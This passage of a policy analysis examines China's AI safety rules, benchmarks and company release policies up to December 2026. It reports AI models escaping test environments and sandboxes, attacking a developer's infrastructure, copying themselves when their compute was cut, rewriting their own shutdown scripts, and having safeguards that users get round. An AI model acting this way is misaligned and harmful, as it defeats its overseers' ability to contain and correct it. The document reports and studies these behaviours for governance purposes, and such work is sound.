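Several observers think the academic debate barely affects policy. In the ChinaTalk conversation, host Jordan Schneider said that talk of existential risk had spread much less in China than in Berkeley. Alvin Wang Graylin, whose contacts are close to Chinese regulators, told Asia Society's readers in 2026 that companies still gave little priority to loss of control, although some safety institutions were paying it more attention.

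In June 2025, Singer and two colleagues wrote that Xi's remarks to the Politburo suggested that the people behind CnAISDA might be influencing China's leaders. As a test, they proposed watching whether senior leaders would engage seriously with the subject and make concrete commitments at the World AI Conference in July. Li Qiang spoke about human control there, but Concordia AI found his main points very similar to those of the previous year. Later in 2025, in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the three concluded that CnAISDA was "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system" and had taken little substantive action.

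Events may also have done more than any scientist to change official language. Sheehan thought the biggest change since late 2025 was Anthropic's Mythos model, which can find serious weaknesses in software. He had heard conflicting accounts of the reaction in Beijing, with some officials shaken and others treating it as another cyber problem. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, soon called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, to be built swiftly (China Daily, *Minister calls for AI risk control system*, 2026). His reasons mostly concerned foreign powers, and he did not need Yao to persuade him.

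Still, an official who reads that AI agents have escaped from a test needs someone to say whether this was an ordinary software fault or an early form of something worse. Yao, Zeng and their colleagues had an interpretation ready years in advance and had already supplied some of the vocabulary.

### A face for foreigners

The state may value these scientists mainly because foreigners like to hear from them. Singer and colleagues thought the government probably backed CnAISDA chiefly to gain a place in international discussions. The association held its launch in France, and in 2025 its website was only in English. Its English name puts safety before development, but its Chinese name reverses the order.

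If this was the plan, it has only partly worked. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy of AI, one of the association's eight members, on a trade blacklist, which makes American institutions wary of working with it. In the autumn of 2026 Xue still complained that the international network of safety institutes had an exclusive attitude.

The signatories also speak to Chinese audiences. In February 2026 a commentator for the *People's Daily* interviewed Zeng about superintelligence, and China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried the interview under the motto "Better slow than sorry". Zhou's working group writes standards for Chinese companies, so its members' role is probably not just to impress foreigners. A scientist whom foreigners respect is useful to the government abroad, and the prestige he earns there may make officials in Beijing more willing to listen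 to him.

The response to Xue's proposal for the World AI Cooperation Organization will help show how much the signatories' access to officials influences policy. The government would give up little by accepting it, since China hosts the organisation and Xi has already endorsed measures against loss of control. If the first working groups deal only with training and technology for developing countries, one of the best-connected signatories will have failed to secure even a committee on the danger that worries him most.

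## Whether official concern has become binding rules and company practice

In April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies banned AI services from offering virtual partners or family members to minors. Concordia AI notes that they had published a draft only the previous December, and the final rule took effect on 15 July. No Chinese regulation of similar force appears to specify what a developer must do if people might lose control of its model. Regulators have so far addressed that danger in guidance, while several companies have voluntarily begun to hold back their most capable models.

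### Binding rules on services and research

The main binding duty on chatbots still comes from the 2023 rules, which require services able to influence public opinion to register and undergo a security assessment. A non-binding national standard of April 2025, GB/T 45654, gives companies criteria for passing the assessment, including numerical thresholds. Zhang and colleagues take the thresholds as a sign that regulators are willing to set standards for what models can do. But the criteria mostly concern content and ordinary security, so a model that disabled its own shutdown script could probably pass if its answers were acceptable.

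The rules also leave out much of what worries the scientists. In an article in *Science*, Chinese legal scholars and employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek wrote that China's regulation targets companies that provide AI services and exempts scientific research and the release of open-source models. But a model might first escape control during research, and nobody can recall an open model after its release. According to AI Safety in China, the scholars and employees saw this problem and suggested "a more cautious approach" to the most advanced models.

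A newer rule does apply to research. On 2 April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other institutions issued measures that require universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees, which must review projects before they proceed. Some high-risk projects also need a second review by experts. The draft had asked for committees only "where conditions permit", but the final version dropped that phrase.

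This is the closest China has come to a legal means of stopping a dangerous experiment before it begins. However, the institution that wants to run the experiment reviews it through its own committee, unless it pays an outside service centre to do the review. When the measures came out, CAICT and an electronics standards body were still planning the supporting standards, on topics such as how to assess risk. Until those standards exist, a company that wanted to let a model rewrite its own training code would probably need a review, but its own committee could decide the risk was acceptable.

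### Guidance on emergencies and agents

On 22 September 2025, TC260 issued guidelines on generative AI emergencies. They ask AI service providers to set up response teams, hold drills, and monitor their models' inputs and outputs in real time. Providers should grade any incident, contain it (for example by suspending the service or retraining the model), and notify regulators if it is significant.

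Companies grade incidents on four levels, according to the importance of the affected service or data, the business loss and the harm to society. TC260's example of the most serious level is large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security. A mass leak of sensitive personal data is one level lower. AI Safety in China found only brief references to AI-driven cyberattacks in the guidelines and nothing on loss of control.

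That omission matters less once an AI system has done visible damage. If an agent broke out of a company's network and attacked a hospital, the company could report a cyberattack without deciding whether it had lost control of the agent. But engineers might discover that a model in training had copied itself to another of the company's machines, without disrupting any customer's service or losing the company money. Under TC260's criteria, this would be a trivial incident or not an incident at all, although regulators could learn more from it than from most data leaks.

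The May 2026 joint guidelines on AI agents come closer to the scientists' concerns, listing "operational loss of control" as a risk. The Straits Times reports that they require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. Under the guidelines, users should also keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions.

The guidelines have low legal rank, but a bigger weakness is that a duty to improve has no obvious minimum. A developer whose monitors used to miss nine in ten rogue actions and now miss eight in ten has improved, and the summary in The Straits Times includes no level of reliability that an agent must reach before release.

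### Scholars' draft laws

A comprehensive AI law could create the missing duties. Three groups of Chinese legal scholars have each drafted one, but none of the drafts has legal force.

The group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences goes furthest on extreme risk. In early 2026 it outlined version 4.0 of its model law, which would require developers of foundation models (large models that others build on) to monitor and assess "catastrophic crises" arising from loss of control or cascading failures, and to use technical measures to prevent them. AI Safety in China reports that the scholars extended these duties to agents. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* reports that the group's model law would also create a dedicated AI regulator and a licensing system for high-risk activities. The draft might therefore let someone outside the company block such an activity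 by refusing a licence.

The second group is based at the China University of Political Science and Law. Its 2024 draft, which CSET translated, has a "human intervention" principle that requires developers to assess and explain safety risks and set up human supervision and audits. In 2026 the group wrote that risks become "systemic and extreme" as AI grows more capable, and called for accountability for extreme risks. Scholars at Nanjing University published the third draft in April 2026. It is only 13 pages and leaves most details to later regulations. It prohibits uses including terrorism and large-scale unlawful surveillance.

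A revised expert draft from 2025 also included protection for whistleblowers, according to Concordia AI. This could matter a good deal, because an employee will usually be the first to notice a dangerous training run.

It is unclear whether any of these drafts will become law. In 2025, after the wording on AI in China's legislative plans changed, Zhang Linghan, the lead author of one of the drafts, argued that lawmakers had not abandoned the subject. According to AI Safety in China's summary of her view, they may add AI provisions to many existing laws instead of rushing to pass a separate one. The Cybersecurity Law's new clause on AI is consistent with this approach, and it places no new obligations on developers. In April 2026, two articles in state media argued that conditions were "not ripe" for a unified AI law. A Foreign Ministry official said in August that research on broader legislation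 was speeding up, but the government does not appear to have published a bill by early December.

### What a developer has to do now

| Instrument | Status | Who should do what | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Binding | Providers of services that can influence opinion register and pass an assessment | Not a test |
| GB/T 45654, April 2025 | Recommended standard | Providers test for 31 kinds of risk | Not among them |
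| Emergency guidelines, September 2025 | Guidance | Service providers prepare for, contain and report incidents | Not mentioned |
| Cybersecurity Law clause, October 2025 | Law | The state improves monitoring and supervision | Not mentioned |
| Ethics review measures, April 2026 | Binding | Institutions review AI projects before they proceed | Depends on later standards |
| Agent guidelines, May 2026 | Guidance | Developers improve detection, blocking and recovery | Named as a risk |
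| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Voluntary | Companies grade risks and choose measures | Described in detail |
| Scholars' drafts | No legal force | Developers prevent catastrophic crises, in one draft | Named in one draft |

No instrument in the table sets a level of danger at which a developer must stop. Developers must test, but for different dangers. A developer might have to report a loss of control, but only because of the damage it caused.

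*China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that a Chinese model got past a British government test environment in August 2026. Chinese authorities do not appear to have commented publicly on the incident or announced an investigation. The closest thing to a response was Framework 3.0, released the following month, which mentions unnamed cases of models escaping from tests. Regulators may have spoken to the developer privately, but they have published no guidance for other companies on what to do after a similar escape.

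California has gone a little further. Since January 2026, a state law has required large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control. Companies must report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Zhang and colleagues put the maximum penalty at one million dollars. But each developer writes its own plan. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leading American companies had published fuller plans as legal deadlines approached, but that these plans sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and independent audits. China is therefore behind California on disclosure, but neither government has decided how dangerous a model must be before its developer has to stop.

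### CAICT's benchmark

CAICT released its AI Safety Benchmark 2.0 on 10 February 2026, providing tests that the government could make compulsory. The first version, from 2024, covered harmful content, resistance to deliberate attacks and safety in use. The new one adds "frontier safety", which includes self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. It also adds tests for agents and for settings such as energy and finance.

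The published results cover much less than the list of tests. In 2025, CAICT published results only on invented facts and on the security of models that write code. In the code-security tests, it assessed fifteen models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series and rated two as high risk, partly because of how often they helped non-professionals produce complete attack code.

The first results under the new benchmark, for early 2026, covered agents that run on users' own devices. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many had trouble refusing unsafe or malicious tasks. AI Safety in China noted that CAICT's test plans for the first half of the year covered only part of the benchmark, and that it was unclear when CAICT would test the rest.

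CAICT can evidently test for some of this behaviour, since it later reproduced several reported incidents. But it has usually published results without naming the models, so a hospital choosing an AI agent could not use the results to avoid the worst one, and developers do not have to fear embarrassment. The benchmark is now mainly a list of things worth measuring, but it would become the most important safety instrument in China if the industry ministry made the frontier tests a condition of release.

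Academic laboratories have shown that such measurements are possible. Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 21 models in situations where they might copy themselves, such as when the system running them cut their computing resources. Over half showed a tendency towards "uncontrolled self-replication". The researchers divided the behaviour into four stages, from detecting a reason to act to checking that the copy worked, so a regulator could in principle require developers to report which stage a model reaches.

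### What companies promise and publish

Seventeen Chinese companies signed safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance in December 2024, pledging to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. Five more signed an updated version in July 2025, and thirteen companies made separate commitments on AI agents in February 2026.

Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI made their strongest promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Along with Western companies, they agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep severe risks below thresholds set in advance. They also agreed to publish frameworks explaining how they would do this. According to Zhang and colleagues, writing in 2026, none of the three had published one. Eight of the twenty signatories worldwide, including some outside China, had broken the same promise.

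The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI wrote in 2025, already offered companies a template. Under the framework, developers should estimate a model's abilities before training it, assess the model before release and monitor it afterwards. "Yellow lines" serve as early warnings that call for stronger protection, and crossing a "red line" can lead to limits on further development or release. The framework provides a structure that official rules lack, but adopting it is voluntary.

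A Concordia AI survey cited by Zhang and colleagues found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. The survey counted only published results, so it could not distinguish companies that tested in secret from those that never tested. In *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, Chang and Hsiao attribute secrecy about such tests, including DeepSeek's, to Beijing's caution about risk information. If they are right, that caution makes it harder for outsiders to learn whether companies are following the state's advice.

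In a more recent count, SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, examined 857 releases by nine leading Chinese developers between 2021 and 15 September 2026. SecurityLab, a Russian news site, reports that only nine of the releases, about 1 percent, had published safety results at launch, and that the firm could link results to 31 in all. When developers published results after launch, the median delay was 42 days and the longest was 349. Only three of the safety documents covered tests of a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

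Those percentages probably make the industry look worse than it is. Nine companies can't have produced 857 major models in six years, so the sample must include many small models and minor updates that pose little danger. But SemiAnalysis also found no published results for 93 percent of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Few of these models are trivial, and some are among the most capable systems.

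### Concordia's risk index

Because developers publish so little, some of the best evidence comes from outside testers. Concordia AI runs a platform that monitors models from 15 leading developers in China and abroad for cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* describes the platform as the first in China devoted to catastrophic risks.

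For each field, Concordia gives a model a Risk Index that takes account of how capable the model is and how safely it behaves. If a model becomes much better at hacking, its index will rise if it gets no better at refusing criminals, but may not if its safeguards also become much stronger. The index is useful for comparing models, but doubling it doesn't mean a catastrophe is twice as likely.

In May 2026 Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss of control had stagnated. This roughly fits Chinese rules, which require companies to stop chatbots from giving forbidden answers but not to show that agents can be shut down. But the pattern may have other causes, since Concordia's platform also tracks American models, and it is easier to train a model to refuse a request than to obey a shutdown order. By August, AI Safety in China was reporting that the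 platform's indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia had launched a new version of the platform in July, so changes in the tests may account for some of the rise.

### Holding back the strongest models

Company practice changed in the second half of 2026. On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that it said nearly matched the best public American models at coding and cybersecurity. According to ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), Z.ai at first gave it only to trusted partners. The company also trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor its work. A Concordia AI researcher, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), believed this was the first time a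 Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying an open release.

Moonshot tried a different method with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, removing cyberattack material from the training data. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so even the weakened version was much better at hacking. Anyone who downloads an open model can also try to train the missing material back into it.

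MiniMax restricted some abilities in the public version of its M4 model and offered them separately to a limited group of Chinese research institutions. Ma (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* that the company had found M4 could combine several weaknesses to escape from a sandbox and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure, and that it strengthened its defences as a result. The admission is useful because MiniMax had no known legal duty to report dangerous behaviour by its own model.

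These measures closely resemble the delayed release and access for vetted users that the IDAIS scientists proposed in London in April. They mostly deal with hackers who might misuse a model, and would do less about a model that acted on its own. The companies may also be trying to pre-empt regulation. In July, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that policy analysts thought regulation of such models might soon change. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a Reuters report from the same month that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. Such limits would keep the technology from rivals but would not protect anyone in China from a model that escaped there.

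### DeepSeek's release policy

DeepSeek has gone further than the others on loss of control. In November 2026 it paid Concordia AI to test whether its V4 Pro model could escape human control. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), Concordia designed and ran the tests, DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and the fee did not depend on them. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that safety had improved but that users could get around the safeguards.

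Open release makes this harder because DeepSeek's filters run on its own servers, and anyone who downloads the model gets it without them. The model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12 percent of cases with the filters on and in 40 percent with them off.

The terms protect Concordia's independence fairly well, but Concordia also co-wrote the risk framework whose red lines DeepSeek uses, and it belongs to the TC260 working group that drafts safety standards. China's system would be sturdier if a second organisation repeated the tests.

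About a week later, on 3 December, DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on "systemic risk". It names loss of control as one of four main dangers, alongside cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, and harmful manipulation. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that the company will sort each new model into one of three tiers for each danger:

- L1 models are weaker than the strongest open model already available. DeepSeek can release them under its standard procedures.
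- L2 models match or beat that open model but not the leading closed ones. They need a comparison with the red lines, measures to reduce the risk and approval from the company's ethics committee.
- L3 models reach or exceed the level of leading closed models. DeepSeek will release the weights only if it can document a safety margin below the red lines.

刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that DeepSeek will test a model without its filters before any open release, and will not release it if the risk is unacceptable. DeepSeek's committee has at least seven members from management, safety, legal, product and other teams, and outside experts join when needed. The committee's Chinese name closely matches that of the committees that became compulsory in April, so the ethics measures may have helped produce China's most detailed company policy on loss of control.

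The tiers are flawed because DeepSeek measures danger against what other companies have released. If a rival released a model that could help design a pathogen, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model would fall into L1 and avoid the committee, so each reckless release would make the next one easier. DeepSeek also relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and has not promised to publish its full analysis of safety margins.

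The gates in the published policy also apply at release, after DeepSeek has trained the model. 刘 reports that two American companies have also acted at the training stage, with OpenAI pausing internal training to meet safety standards and Anthropic postponing the start of training for its next model from November to January. No leading Chinese developer is known to have paused a training run for fear of losing control of the result.
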